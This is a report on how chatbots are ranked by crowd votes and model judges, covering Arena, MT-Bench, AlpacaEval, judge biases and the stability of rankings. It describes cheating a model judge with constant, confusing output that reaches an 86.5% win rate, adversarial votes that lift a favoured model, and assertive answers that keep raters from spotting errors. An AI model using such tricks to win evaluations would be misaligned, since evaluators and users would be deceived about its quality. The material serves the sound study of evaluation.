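Anand and colleagues measured how many raters a ranking needs. They collected over 120,000 comparisons of seven speech systems from 1,915 native speakers of ten languages. They then recalculated the ranking with fewer raters to find how many were needed for a rank correlation of 0.95 with the full ranking. About 100 raters were enough for all seven systems. Five systems took about 200, because the target is stricter for a shorter list. Swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation to 0.90 in a list of five, which misses the target, but only to 0.96 in a list of seven.

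The number of different sentences also mattered. With 200 raters, a stable ranking of three systems required about 500 different sentences, while a ranking of five or seven required about 1,000.

These numbers are encouraging if you only want a rough order, but the systems in this study were far apart, with 323 points between first and last. At 100 raters, the 95% intervals were about 21 points wide on average, nearly as wide as the gap between first and tenth place in Arena's text ranking in late November 2026. Matching the full ranking is also an easier test than keeping the same order after removing the most influential votes, as Huang, Shen and colleagues did with Arena's data.

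### Paying voters with free access

Open voting doesn't require paying raters, but somebody has to pay for the answers that visitors get for free. According to Arena's *$100M in eight months*, the site has handled over 700 million conversations, or roughly eight or nine for each of its 82 million votes. When Arena raised money in January 2026, it said some of the funding would cover the cost of running the platform (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

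At HUMAINE's rate, 82 million comparisons would cost about £185 million. Arena's votes usually take less time than HUMAINE's, so they would cost less, but no academic group could pay for ratings on that scale.

The arrangement works only if someone buys the results. Arena's annualised revenue from evaluations passed $100 million in June 2026, up from $30 million in December, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Customers pay by usage, so this revenue could fall quickly. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, said the company competes "for the same dollar" as firms such as Mercor and Scale AI, so AI developers evidently see free votes and paid ratings as partial substitutes.

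Yupp compensated users more directly for their ratings. It launched in June 2025 with $33 million from investors and offered free access to more than 500 models. SiliconANGLE's *Yupp launches with $33M to build crypto-incentivized AI evaluation platform* (2025) describes how users earned credits by saying which answer they preferred and why, with more credits for better feedback. They could spend the credits on further use of the models or exchange them for money.

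Yupp announced its closure on 31 March 2026. It had attracted over 1.3 million users and some AI laboratories as paying customers, but it had not found enough demand for its product, according to the Chinese news report *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (凤凰网, 2026). In a statement that Infinity Compliance reproduces, Yupp's founder, Pankaj Gupta, blamed the industry's move from single models to agents that work with many tools. That explanation fits Arena's own move into agent rankings, though Arena's sales more than tripled over the same months. A large number of users is evidently not enough to support a voting site, and a ranking that depends on such a site may disappear with the company.

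### GPT-4 as a judge in 2023

Advocates argue that model judges avoid most of this expense and delay, and agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) provided the evidence that made this argument popular. The researchers belonged to the university group that ran Chatbot Arena, and they considered human ratings the best measure of preference but "exceptionally slow and costly".

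MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and role-play, and each question has a follow-up. In one example, a model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered all the questions. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs and cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, judged the same pairs.

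To limit the effect of order, the researchers showed GPT-4 each pair of answers twice, once in each order. If its two verdicts conflicted, they recorded a tie. The table shows agreement on the first question of each conversation, with kappa calculated from the chance levels in the last column.

| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ties | 85% (kappa 0.70) | 81% (kappa 0.62) | 50% |
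| With ties | 66% (kappa 0.49) | 63% (kappa 0.45) | 33% |

The well-known 85% figure leaves out more than a third of the votes, including every case in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped positions. With ties included, GPT-4 still agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with each other, but all the agreement rates are much lower.

GPT-4's small lead over the human figure doesn't mean that it was a better judge than a person. Individual raters make random mistakes, and both people's mistakes reduce the agreement between them. If each person picked the majority's choice 89.4% of the time, two people would agree 81% of the time, as they did here. A judge that always picked the majority's choice would then agree with a random person 89.4% of the time, more than GPT-4's 85%.

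Agreement also depended on which models GPT-4 was comparing, ranging from about 70% for the most closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. Some comparisons were easy because the six models included LLaMA-13B, which had no training as an assistant. Leading models in 2026 are much closer in quality, so the figure of about 70% is probably a better guide to how well such a judge would do on them.

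When a person disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers sometimes showed them its explanation. People called its judgement reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 can help people judge better. Its explanations may have pointed out real errors, but a fluent explanation can also persuade people when it is wrong, and the study didn't separate these two effects.

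### Order, length and a judge's own answers

Zheng and colleagues also looked for biases in model judges. In one test, they checked whether the order of the answers affected the verdict. They asked GPT-3.5 for two answers to the same question, so that neither was likely to be much better, and had three models judge each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2%, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, in 23.8%. Claude-v1 favoured whichever answer came first in 75.0% of cases.

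To test for length bias, the team took 23 answers that contained a list and added a reworded copy of the list to each, with no new information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version 21 of the 23 times, and GPT-4 did so twice.

The evidence that judges favour their own answers was weaker. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than human raters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one about 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. The researchers concluded they had too little data to settle the question.

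Model judges also made mistakes on maths they could do themselves. In 20 trials that included a wrong answer, GPT-4 accepted the wrong answer 14 times, apparently because the submitted answers misled it. Asking it to solve the problem before judging reduced this to six, and showing it a solution it had produced separately reduced it to three.

*Judging the Judges* (Shi et al., 2025) compared 15 model judges on more than 150,000 judgements and found that the order in which answers were shown affected the results in a way too systematic to be chance. The effect varied between judges and tasks, and was strongest when the two answers were close in quality. Running each comparison in both orders removes the bias from the average, but if a judge always picks the first of two similar answers, the two runs produce a tie and no information about which is better.

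Chen, Wei and colleagues, in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), used maths, factual and programming questions with known answers to separate bias from accuracy. Stronger models often preferred their own answers because those answers were correct. But when their own answers were wrong, stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to prefer them anyway. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced the problem. Bias is harder to separate from accuracy on open-ended questions without an answer key, so a developer who uses its own model as the judge can't tell how much of a good score is deserved.

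### AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard

Two benchmarks made testing with a model judge routine. One of them, AlpacaEval, has 805 instructions. For each instruction, the judge compares the tested model's answer with that of a fixed reference model, and the score is the tested model's win rate. In the second version, GPT-4 Turbo served as both the judge and the reference. A full run took a few minutes and cost less than $10, while 805 human comparisons at HUMAINE's rate would cost about £1,800.

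The judge was cheap, but its bias towards long answers was a serious weakness. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), told GPT-4 Turbo to be brief or to be wordy and compared the results with its own normal answers. The brief answers had a win rate of 22.9%, and the wordy ones 64.3%.

To correct for this, they fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, to the judge's verdicts. In outline:

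log-odds of winning = difference in model quality + effect of the length difference + difficulty of the instruction

They then set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate to estimate how the model would have done if both answers had been equally long. The win rates of the brief and wordy versions of GPT-4 Turbo moved to 41.9% and 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Since Arena's voters may also favor long answers, the improvement suggests that the judge's bias toward length was stronger than theirs.

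The correction accounts for length but does not prevent deliberate deception. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Xiaosen Zheng, Pang and colleagues answered every instruction with the same irrelevant text, written to confuse the judge about the format of its task. A human rater would have rejected the text at a glance, but it achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%.

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes Arena-Hard, a benchmark built by Chatbot Arena's organisers. They grouped about 200,000 prompts from the site's visitors by topic, then used a language model to select 500 that were specific, complex and demanding. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers with those of an older GPT-4, in both orders, for about $20 per model. The rankings had a 98.6% correlation with human preference rankings and separated models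 about three times as well as MT-Bench did. Arena-Hard keeps one advantage of open voting, prompts written by real users, but developers can prepare for the 500 prompts once they are public.

Correlations this high can hide disagreement at the top of a ranking. If a judge ranks the bottom 15 of 20 models exactly as people do but reverses the top five, the Spearman rank correlation is still 0.97. A developer using that judge to choose between two leading models could pick the one people rank lower.

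### Checking judges against flawed votes

Both benchmarks owe much of their credibility to their agreement with Chatbot Arena. But this agreement is an imperfect test of a judge if human votes don't reliably measure quality. Suppose voters pick the worse answer in 20% of comparisons because it is better written. A judge that always picked the better answer would agree with the votes only 80% of the time, while a judge that shared the voters' bias towards good writing could reach 100% and be rated more highly despite being less accurate.

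Model judges also aren't independent of human raters. Zheng and colleagues expected GPT-4 to match human preferences partly because developers had trained such models with RLHF. A judge trained on human preferences may agree with human voters because it has learned the same mistakes.

Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, tried a cheap alternative to collecting new ratings. They weighted each question in existing exam-style benchmarks so that the total score would rank models in the order people prefer, which they estimated by having a reward model score the models' answers. For models with 70 billion or more parameters, weighting raised the share of pairs that matched the reward model's order for helpfulness from 54% to 78%. For honesty, the team used reward models based on UltraFeedback, a dataset of ratings by GPT-4.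 The result suggests that old benchmarks contain useful information about such preferences, but it needs to be tested against people's choices.

Gutierrez and colleagues also cite a finding that even judges that agree well with people on single answers can rank models badly. A judge's random errors don't change the ranking if there are enough comparisons, but errors that always favour one company move its models up. A judge that makes such errors in only 10% of comparisons therefore distorts the ranking, even though it agrees with people more often than a judge that gets 20% wrong at random.

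One way to avoid this circularity is to check model judges against something other than popularity, such as facts that experts can verify. Judges have become very good at assessing such facts. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks for AI agents, experts and a model judge marked finished work against specific requirements, such as whether a calculated value was correct. The judge agreed with experts on 96.2% of these marks (kappa 0.91), and experts agreed with each other on 99.8%.

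Agreement was much lower when graders had to choose the better piece of work. *GDPval* used a model trained to imitate its expert graders. The model agreed with the experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement between experts. If chance agreement is 50%, those figures correspond to kappas of about 0.32 and 0.42. The model was nearly as consistent as an expert, but only because the experts were not very consistent with each other.

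People who set their own standards differ further. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three people who had graded in business schools wrote their own marking schemes before seeing the automated ones. Their scores had a rank correlation of only 0.54 with the model judge's. Yet they called 96% of the judge's scores acceptable or mainly acceptable, and in 74% of cases they thought the judge's score was at least as good as their own. "Acceptable" is a lenient standard, and people may accept a plausible score that they would not have chosen.

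A more capable model doesn't always agree more closely with human raters. *JudgmentBench* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini on quality judgements that people had already made. When the models compared pieces of work directly, their average rank correlation with the human order was 0.375 for GPT-5.4 and 0.611 for GPT-5.4-mini. When they marked the work against a rubric, the correlations fell to 0.200 and 0.242. This supports the use of pairwise judgements, but replacing the human raters with either model would still have changed many results.

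### Combining human and model ratings

A benchmark doesn't have to choose between a few expensive ratings and many cheap ones. Prediction-powered inference, introduced in 2023 by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues in a paper of that name, uses a small set of human ratings to correct a large set of model ratings. (This is the same Angelopoulos who now runs Arena, a company with an interest in human ratings remaining necessary.)

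Suppose a judge compares two models on N prompts and people rate a further n prompts, which the judge also rates. With each verdict coded as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the estimated win rate is

λ × (judge's average on the N prompts) + average of (human verdict − λ × judge's verdict) on the n prompts

The number λ sets how much weight the judge gets. At 0, the formula uses only the human ratings. At 1, it takes the judge's result and corrects it by the average error. For example, a judge might give model A a 58% win rate on 20,000 prompts. If, on the 1,000 prompts rated by both the judge and people, the judge gives A 57% and people give it 52%, the judge overstates A's win rate by five points. With λ at 1, the combined estimate is 58 − 5 = 53%.

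The corrected estimate is unbiased even if the judge is badly biased, provided that the prompts people rate are a random sample of the whole set. A poor judge just saves less money. With the best choice of λ and a very large N, the number of human ratings needed falls by a factor of

1 − ρ²

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. When both pick each model about half the time, ρ equals kappa. The table applies this to the earlier task of distinguishing 52% from 50%, which takes 2,401 human ratings without a judge. It ignores ties and the small cost of the judge.

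| How often judge and person agree | ρ | Human ratings needed | Pay at £2.25 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.90 | 456 | £1,030 |
| 85% | 0.70 | 1,225 | £2,760 |
| 70% | 0.40 | 2,017 | £4,540 |
| 66% | 0.32 | 2,155 | £4,850 |

The choice of λ matters when the judge is weak. At 66% agreement, giving the judge full weight would produce a less precise estimate than ignoring it.

Savings in practice have been moderate. Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues reported in *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) that adding GPT-4's ratings to 1,000 human ratings could give estimates as precise as those from up to 1,500 human ratings alone. By the formula, that 50% gain corresponds to a judge that agrees with people about 79% of the time.

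The method corrects the judge towards the human raters, so it keeps any mistakes those raters share. It also saves the least on close contests, which are the most expensive to rate because they need the most votes. On the closest pairs in the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 agreed with people only about 70% of the time. At that level of agreement, a team would still have to pay for 84% of the human ratings.

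## Whether raters agree and rankings hold steady

Correcting a model judge towards human ratings makes sense only if people would give roughly the same ratings a second time. They may not, because voters can be careless, careful voters can want different things, there may be too few votes, and people's standards can change. A popular site can easily collect more votes, but that fully solves only the shortage of votes.

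| Cause | Example | What more votes do |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | A visitor clicks without reading | Recover the right order, but leave the gaps between models too small |
| Real disagreement | One voter wants a short answer and another a thorough one | Measure the split more exactly without resolving it |
| Too few votes | A new model wins 60 of its first 100 votes by luck | Cure the problem |
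| Changing standards | An answer that impressed people in 2023 disappoints them in 2024 | Nothing, and votes from different years mix different standards |

### Careless votes

Suppose a share *r* of voters click at random, and careful voters would prefer model A with probability *p*. A then wins

(1 − r) × p + r / 2

of the votes, so its lead over an even 50% shrinks by the factor 1 − r. The number of votes needed to detect a lead depends on the square of its size. If 10% of votes are random, a site needs 23% more votes to detect the same difference, and if 20% are random it needs 56% more. A site with millions of votes can afford that, provided that careless voters are equally common whichever models are on show.

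Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested how much damage bad votes do when the total number of votes is fixed. They treated about 57,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models as the truth, then replaced some with random verdicts, which they call apathetic votes. The table shows the ranks of the three models they followed.

| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
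|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Mistral 7B | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |
| Llama 2 13B | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |

With 10% random votes, two of the three models moved five places. But the effect didn't grow steadily. Llama 2 13B fell two places at 5% and rose five at 10%, which looks like chance in a crowded part of the ranking. The average model in this dataset has about 1,800 votes and a margin of error of roughly ±16 points, so a fresh sample of careful votes could probably have moved these models several places too. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what share of Arena's voters are apathetic, so the 10% is an assumption.

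They also simulated adversarial votes from someone who recognises a favoured model's answers and always votes for it. When 10% of votes were adversarial, each of the three models rose at least four places.

Careless votes are hard to remove because a random verdict looks like an unusual opinion. Zhao and colleagues think it may be easier to spot careless voters than careless votes. People who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which models are better overall, so a voter whose overall ranking resembles nobody else's is suspicious. This check only works for people who vote often.

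### When careful raters disagree

Zhao and colleagues call their third kind of bad vote "arbitrary"; it comes from people who are doing their best. They recruited four computer science undergraduates interested in language technology, gave them unlimited time, and let them ask for clarification. The students assessed answers to open questions such as "How can the education system be improved?" on criteria including reasoning, organisation and writing style.

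The students' agreement was very low. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, ranged from −0.12 to 0.27 across the pairs of models and criteria. Even when the students compared GPT-3.5 with the much stronger GPT-4o, it was only 0.10 on reasoning and 0.20 on writing style. Four students are a small sample, and the researchers chose subjective questions, so agreement on programming or arithmetic could be much higher. But the result shows a risk in removing voters who often disagree with others, because some will be careful people who asked open questions.

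Other research suggests that much disagreement isn't caused by carelessness. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the disagreements in existing preference data into ten types. Most had causes such as requests that left out something important or differences in the style of the answers. For instance, if a request for a poem about autumn doesn't specify whether it should rhyme, two sensible raters could assume different things. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, separates random variation of this sort from systematic variation, which follows a pattern that a statistical model could learn.

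Model A might win 55% of votes because everyone finds the two models nearly equal, or because 55% of people firmly prefer A and 45% firmly prefer B. The win rate is the same in both cases, and collecting more votes wouldn't change it. But in the second case, a modest change in who visits the site could reverse the order.

Zhao and colleagues don't think a site should discard arbitrary votes. If leading models do equally well on many of the questions people ask, the scores ought to reflect that. Arbitrary votes become a problem when such questions crowd out the ones on which models differ.

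### Removing the most influential votes

Even in a large dataset, the order of two models can depend on a handful of votes. Huang and colleagues developed a test for this, which looks for the small set of votes whose removal would do the most to change the ranking. Trying every possible set is out of the question. MIT News' *Study*, an article about the research, gives the number of ways to remove 57 votes from 57,000 as more than 10 to the power of 194. The test takes a shortcut:

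1. Fit the Bradley–Terry scores to all the votes and find the gap between the two models of interest, such as first and second place.
2. Estimate each vote's influence, meaning how much the gap would change if that vote counted slightly less.
3. Remove the votes whose loss would shrink the gap most, up to a limit such as 1% of the total.
4. Fit the scores again without those votes and check whether the two models have swapped places. If they haven't, try the next closest pair.

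The influence of a vote depends largely on how surprising it was. If we ignore the small knock-on changes in other models' scores, removing one vote changes a model's strength by about

(expected result − actual result) / (sum of p(1 − p) over all the model's votes)

where *p* is the model's chance of winning each vote. Suppose a leading model has 2,000 votes with an average p(1 − p) of 0.2, so the sum is 400. It then loses to a weak model that it had a 90% chance of beating. Removing that vote raises its strength by 0.9/400, or about 0.4 points on the Arena scale. Removing an expected win over the same weak model would lower it by only 0.04 points.

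Because the last step recalculates the scores exactly, every ranking change the test finds is real. But it can miss changes when several votes have a large effect together and little effect individually. It runs in under three minutes on a personal computer for a dataset of about 50,000 votes.

The table shows how many votes Huang and colleagues had to remove. The middle column uses plain scores, and the last column uses Chatbot Arena's old rule, which let models with overlapping confidence intervals share first place.

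| Votes | Removed to change the leader | Removed to change who shares first place |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 2 of 57,477 (0.003%) | 29 (0.05%) |
| Chatbot Arena, model judge | 9 of 49,938 (0.02%) | 75 (0.15%) |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 (0.09%) | 125 (0.42%) |
| WebDev Arena (web pages) | 18 of 10,501 (0.17%) | 160 (1.5%) |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | 61 of 24,469 (0.25%) | 25 (0.10%) |
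| MT-Bench, human raters | 92 of 3,355 (2.7%) | 92 (2.7%) |

Search Arena needed fewer removals under the shared rule because another model could tie for first place as soon as the intervals touched, without overtaking anyone.

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes made two versions of GPT-4 swap places in the ranking. In both votes, one of those versions had lost to a much weaker model. One visitor had asked how to package Python code, and the other had asked for C++ project ideas for a CV. When the researchers gave both pairs of answers to GPT-5.1, it rated GPT-4's answer clearly better each time. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior researcher, told MIT News that the voters may have clicked the wrong button, not paid attention, or not known which answer was better.

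### How much a change of leader matters

The test removes the worst possible votes, which is very different from random error. Huang and colleagues also ran 100 trials that each removed a random 1% of votes. On Chatbot Arena, the leader kept first place in 77 trials, even though each removed nearly 300 times as many votes as the two that could change the result. On every other dataset, the leader kept first place in all 100. Random removal takes votes for and against a model roughly in proportion, so their effects mostly cancel, whereas the targeted test takes votes from one side only.

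Removing selected votes can reverse any small lead, even a statistically significant one. Suppose A beats B by 5,200 votes to 4,800. That lead is well beyond sampling error, but removing 401 of A's wins, about 4% of the votes, puts B ahead. With a million votes in the same proportions, it would still take about 4%. Collecting more votes therefore narrows the margin of error but doesn't increase the percentage that must be removed to reverse the order. That percentage depends on the size of the lead as a share of the votes.

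Huang and colleagues confirmed that near-ties are a large part of why removing a few votes can change the top-ranked model. Changing the leader in the Chatbot Arena data took two removals, but it took 38 after they deleted the second-placed model and 63 after they deleted the second to fifth. Rankings based on game results rather than votes can also change when little data is removed. Removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games was enough to change the top-ranked NBA team.

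The tiny percentages also make the result look more dramatic than it is, because most of the votes are irrelevant to the two leading models. Every vote that the test removed from Chatbot Arena involved at least one of the two models that swapped places, but the percentages are based on votes for all 64 models. Gemini 4 Carbon led the text ranking by seven points in late November 2026. If its opponents were about as strong as it was, removing roughly 86 of its wins, which is 2% of its own votes and 0.001% of all votes in the ranking, would have erased that lead.

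This also affects the comparison with MT-Bench, which has only six models. MT-Bench's leader was about 800 times as hard to displace as Chatbot Arena's when measured against all votes, and still about 75 times as hard when measured against the votes of an average model in each dataset (8% against 0.1%).

Other individual ranks can be just as fragile as first place. Huang and colleagues found that removing one vote was enough to change which models were in the top 10, or which were in the top 20. The order as a whole is much harder to disturb. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) used the same Chatbot Arena data and reversed the 30 votes that would most disturb the whole order. Their result implies that only about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models changed places. Random changes had almost no effect.

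When two votes could swap the ranks of two models, a user who chooses the lower-ranked one loses almost nothing, at least in average appeal. This fragility matters more to a buyer who pays extra for the top-ranked model, or to anyone who takes a new leader as evidence that one company has moved ahead. Broderick warns that nobody can assume such a leader will consistently outperform the others in use. The test gives little reason to doubt a 100-point gap between models.

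### Rising standards

Users often complain that a chatbot has got worse. The developer may have changed it, or users may now expect more. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026) separated these explanations by studying only models that had not changed, which were either dated versions that developers publish as fixed or models with published weights. Chatbot Arena's public records contained 1,260,967 votes on pairs of such models, cast between May 2023 and August 2024. The researchers compared verdicts on the same pair at different times, so differences in quality between pairs could not affect the result.

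"Both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% of the total, and their share for the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, which accounts for 92% of the votes, it rose by 1.91 points a month. These estimates combine many overlapping pairs, most of which were on the site for only a few months. A more direct check compared an early and a late period for the 14 pairs with at least 50 votes in each. The share rose for all 14 pairs, and overall it went from 15.5% to 23.3%, or about 1.5 points a month.

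Choices between the two answers changed much less. When voters picked a winner, they picked the stronger model about two-thirds of the time. In 2024 that share had a trend of 0.00 points a month, with a 95% margin of about ±0.25 points. The evidence for 2023 is less clear because the share fell in the first few months, when there were few votes and few models.

Chen and colleagues then checked whether something other than the voters could explain the rise.

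| Possible explanation | What the researchers did | Monthly rise in "both are bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Harder questions | Adjusted for language, subject, difficulty and length of conversation | 1.57 points |
| Harder questions | Used only short conversations with easy English prompts | 1.30 points |
| Hidden changes to the models | Used only models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 points |
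| Changes to the website | Measured the rise only between updates to the voting page | 1.03 to 2.61 points |
| Different visitors | Compared each voter with the same voter at other times | 1.90 points |
| Different visitors | Compared the same voter's verdicts on the same pair | 2.30 points |

Later visitors started out harsher too. Their first recorded vote on a given pair was 1.25 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad" for each month later they arrived. But voters were no harsher immediately after seeing a strong model. The researchers think people gradually adjust their standards to the AI they are used to, on Arena or elsewhere.

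This would also explain why better models didn't make voters happier. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the average model on the site improved by 245 points, enough to win about 78% of contests against the earlier models. But the share of all votes that were "both are bad" went from 19.4% to 20.6%.

The study has important limitations. It identifies voters by network address, so one "voter" may be a whole office. The records don't include the text of the prompts, and the researchers' adjustments may have missed some increase in difficulty. The researchers also can't tell whether people demanded better answers or became better at noticing faults. The data end in August 2024. Still, all of these checks would be unlikely to show a rise if voters' standards had stayed the same.

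The drift was easy to correct because it was similar for all the models. For each of 18 frequently judged models, the researchers estimated the monthly change from pairs that didn't include that model, then subtracted it. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 appeared to be getting significantly worse. The correction reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A site could do the same by keeping a few unchanged models in use and reporting how verdicts on them change.

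### Absolute ratings and comparisons

A side-by-side comparison cancels out changes in one person's standards over time, just as it cancels out differences in leniency between people. An absolute rating does not, so a 4 out of 5 from 2024 may not mean the same as one from 2026. Chen and colleagues studied only one button, but the problem probably affects numerical grades as well, and it could affect safety judgements. If the number of answers that users flag as harmful doubles in a year, the model may have become worse, or the users may have become stricter.

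A test for drift has to use the same kind of rating as the data it checks. OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project checked for drift with comparisons, which stayed roughly constant, but Chen and colleagues' findings suggest that the raters could still have become stricter in their 1-to-7 grades.

Rising standards can still affect a ranking built from comparisons if "both are bad" votes count as ties. Suppose the stronger of two models consistently wins 66.5% of decisive votes, but decisive votes fall from 70% of the total to 56%, about as much as they fell in the first seven months of 2024. If all other votes count as ties, the stronger model's lead shrinks from 82 points to 65. The order stays the same, but the models appear closer in quality.

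Chen and colleagues suggest asking raters each time which answer is better and whether it is acceptable, since a choice between two answers doesn't record whether either was good enough. They don't recommend removing all drift from the acceptability ratings, because people's needs may really have grown. A site could publish the current figure alongside one adjusted to a fixed standard.

### Confidence intervals and shared ranks

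Public rankings publish scores with margins of error, which address the problem of too few votes but not the other three problems. A margin of error describes how much a score would vary if the site drew another sample of votes from the same sort of people, asking the same sort of questions. It does not account for changes in who votes or what they ask.

Intervals may also be too narrow if votes aren't independent. In the 2024 Arena data, Bakshi and colleagues found that results for pairs of models varied 1.71 times as much as their formula predicts for independent votes, though the figure was only 1.13 in newer data. If all of the extra variation came from correlated votes, the true margins of error in 2024 would have been about 1.3 times as wide as a simple calculation gives, but some of it may reflect errors in the formula. Similarly, Chen and colleagues' margin of error for the monthly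 rise more than doubled when they allowed for events that affected all votes in the same week.

Shared ranks handle near-ties well. If two votes can swap two models, their confidence intervals overlap, so the old Arena rule would have put both versions of GPT-4 in first place, whichever scored higher. The rule still needed a cut-off for sharing first place, and removing 29 votes was enough to move a model across it.

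Oyarhoseini and colleagues set a stricter condition, requiring the lower model to overtake the higher one by enough that their intervals no longer overlapped. Meeting it took 13 times as many changes on average as a simple swap, but only 19 removals at the boundary between 22nd and 23rd place on Chatbot Arena. Some positions in a long ranking apparently rest on very little evidence, even when the dataset is large.

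### Expert raters and repeated ratings

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench was the hardest ranking to change because it used expert raters and carefully designed questions. That may be right, but its six models also differed widely in ability, and the study didn't separate these explanations. Replacing people with a model judge made the leader harder to displace on Chatbot Arena but easier to displace on MT-Bench. Experts should make fewer careless mistakes, but they can't settle a question of taste, as Zhao and colleagues' students found.

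Another option is to have several people rate the same answers. This is the most direct way to find out how much raters disagree, which open voting can't measure well because each conversation usually gets one vote. But it's an inefficient way to rank models. Suppose a team has a fixed total of *T* ratings, with *k* people rating each prompt. The variance of the estimated win rate, which is the square of its standard error, is then roughly

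(k × variation between prompts + variation between raters) / T

When the total number of ratings is fixed, collecting more ratings per prompt means the team covers fewer prompts, which increases the error from variation between prompts. With 1,000 ratings, a prompt variation of 0.05 and a rater variation of 0.20, the margin of error is 3.1 percentage points with one rating per prompt and 4.2 points with five.

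The simulations in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) support this for results that count how many items each model wins. For measures of how far a model's output is from people's ratings, having more raters per item worked better. With 1,000 items, a difference between two models on one such measure became statistically significant only with at least 25 raters per item. A sensible compromise for a preference benchmark is to collect single votes on most prompts and repeated ratings on a small random sample, to estimate how much of the variation comes from the raters.

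Asking voters for more information could also help. Huang and colleagues suggest recording how confident each voter is, and Zhao and colleagues suggest asking for a reason, which might make careless voters think harder or skip the vote. Both take more of voters' time, and an open site depends on people being willing to vote for free.

### Estimating each rater's reliability

Instead of removing suspicious voters, a ranking can give them less weight. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, add a reliability score θ for each rater to the usual formula:

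P(this rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ × (a − b)))

If A is one unit stronger than B, a rater with θ = 1 picks A 73% of the time, and one with θ = 2 does so 88% of the time. A rater with θ = 0 is guessing, and one with a negative θ tends to pick the weaker model. The method estimates the raters' reliability and the models' strengths together. It has to assume that most raters have a positive θ, because reversing the ranking and the sign of every θ would fit the votes equally well.

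The researchers tested this on early Chatbot Arena data by changing some real raters' verdicts at random, turning them all into ties, or reversing them. The method identified these raters with about 90% accuracy. In most of the tests, its ranking changed only about 30% as much as the ordinary method's. On the unaltered votes, it predicted results only slightly better than the ordinary method.

The method also needs far more votes per person than most visitors cast. The original data came from about 13,000 network addresses, but Liu and colleagues kept only raters with at least 50 votes, which left 42 people and 13% of the votes. A company with a regular panel could use the method much more easily than an open site.

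A more basic difficulty is that θ measures agreement with other raters, as the researchers acknowledge. A pharmacist who votes against well-written answers because they give the wrong dose will often disagree with the crowd, so the method will give the pharmacist's votes less weight.

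## Whether raters reward correct answers or pleasing ones

Raters who agree may still share a mistake, such as trusting a confident tone, and collecting more votes will then only make the wrong result look more certain. To find out how often this happens, researchers have to compare ratings with an independent check, such as careful fact-checking or a known correct answer.

### Confident answers and missed errors

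*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) is an early example of this comparison. Blunsom and Bartolo worked at Cohere, and two of the four models in the first experiment were Cohere's. The researchers collected 900 texts (news summaries, product descriptions and answers to "how to" questions) and recruited two separate groups of raters through Prolific. One group said whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error. The other rated each text's overall quality from 1 to 5 by their own standards.

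The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the quality grade. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most. Factual errors and statements that misrepresented the material in the prompt lowered it much less. Four kinds of error, including harmful content, had no measurable effect. But fewer than 1% of the texts contained them, so this isn't evidence that people tolerate harm.

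People seem to dislike refusals more than some model judges do. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) estimates how much credit an answer gets for fulfilling a sensitive request instead of refusing it. As a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave about four percentage points less credit than human raters did, while other model judges were closer to the human raters.

Raters gave factual errors little weight, perhaps because they didn't mind them or didn't notice them. A second experiment suggests that they often don't notice. Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions about tone, such as to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or to sound cautious and uncertain. Raters saw only the resulting 1,500 answers and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table leaves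 out answers in which the model refused.

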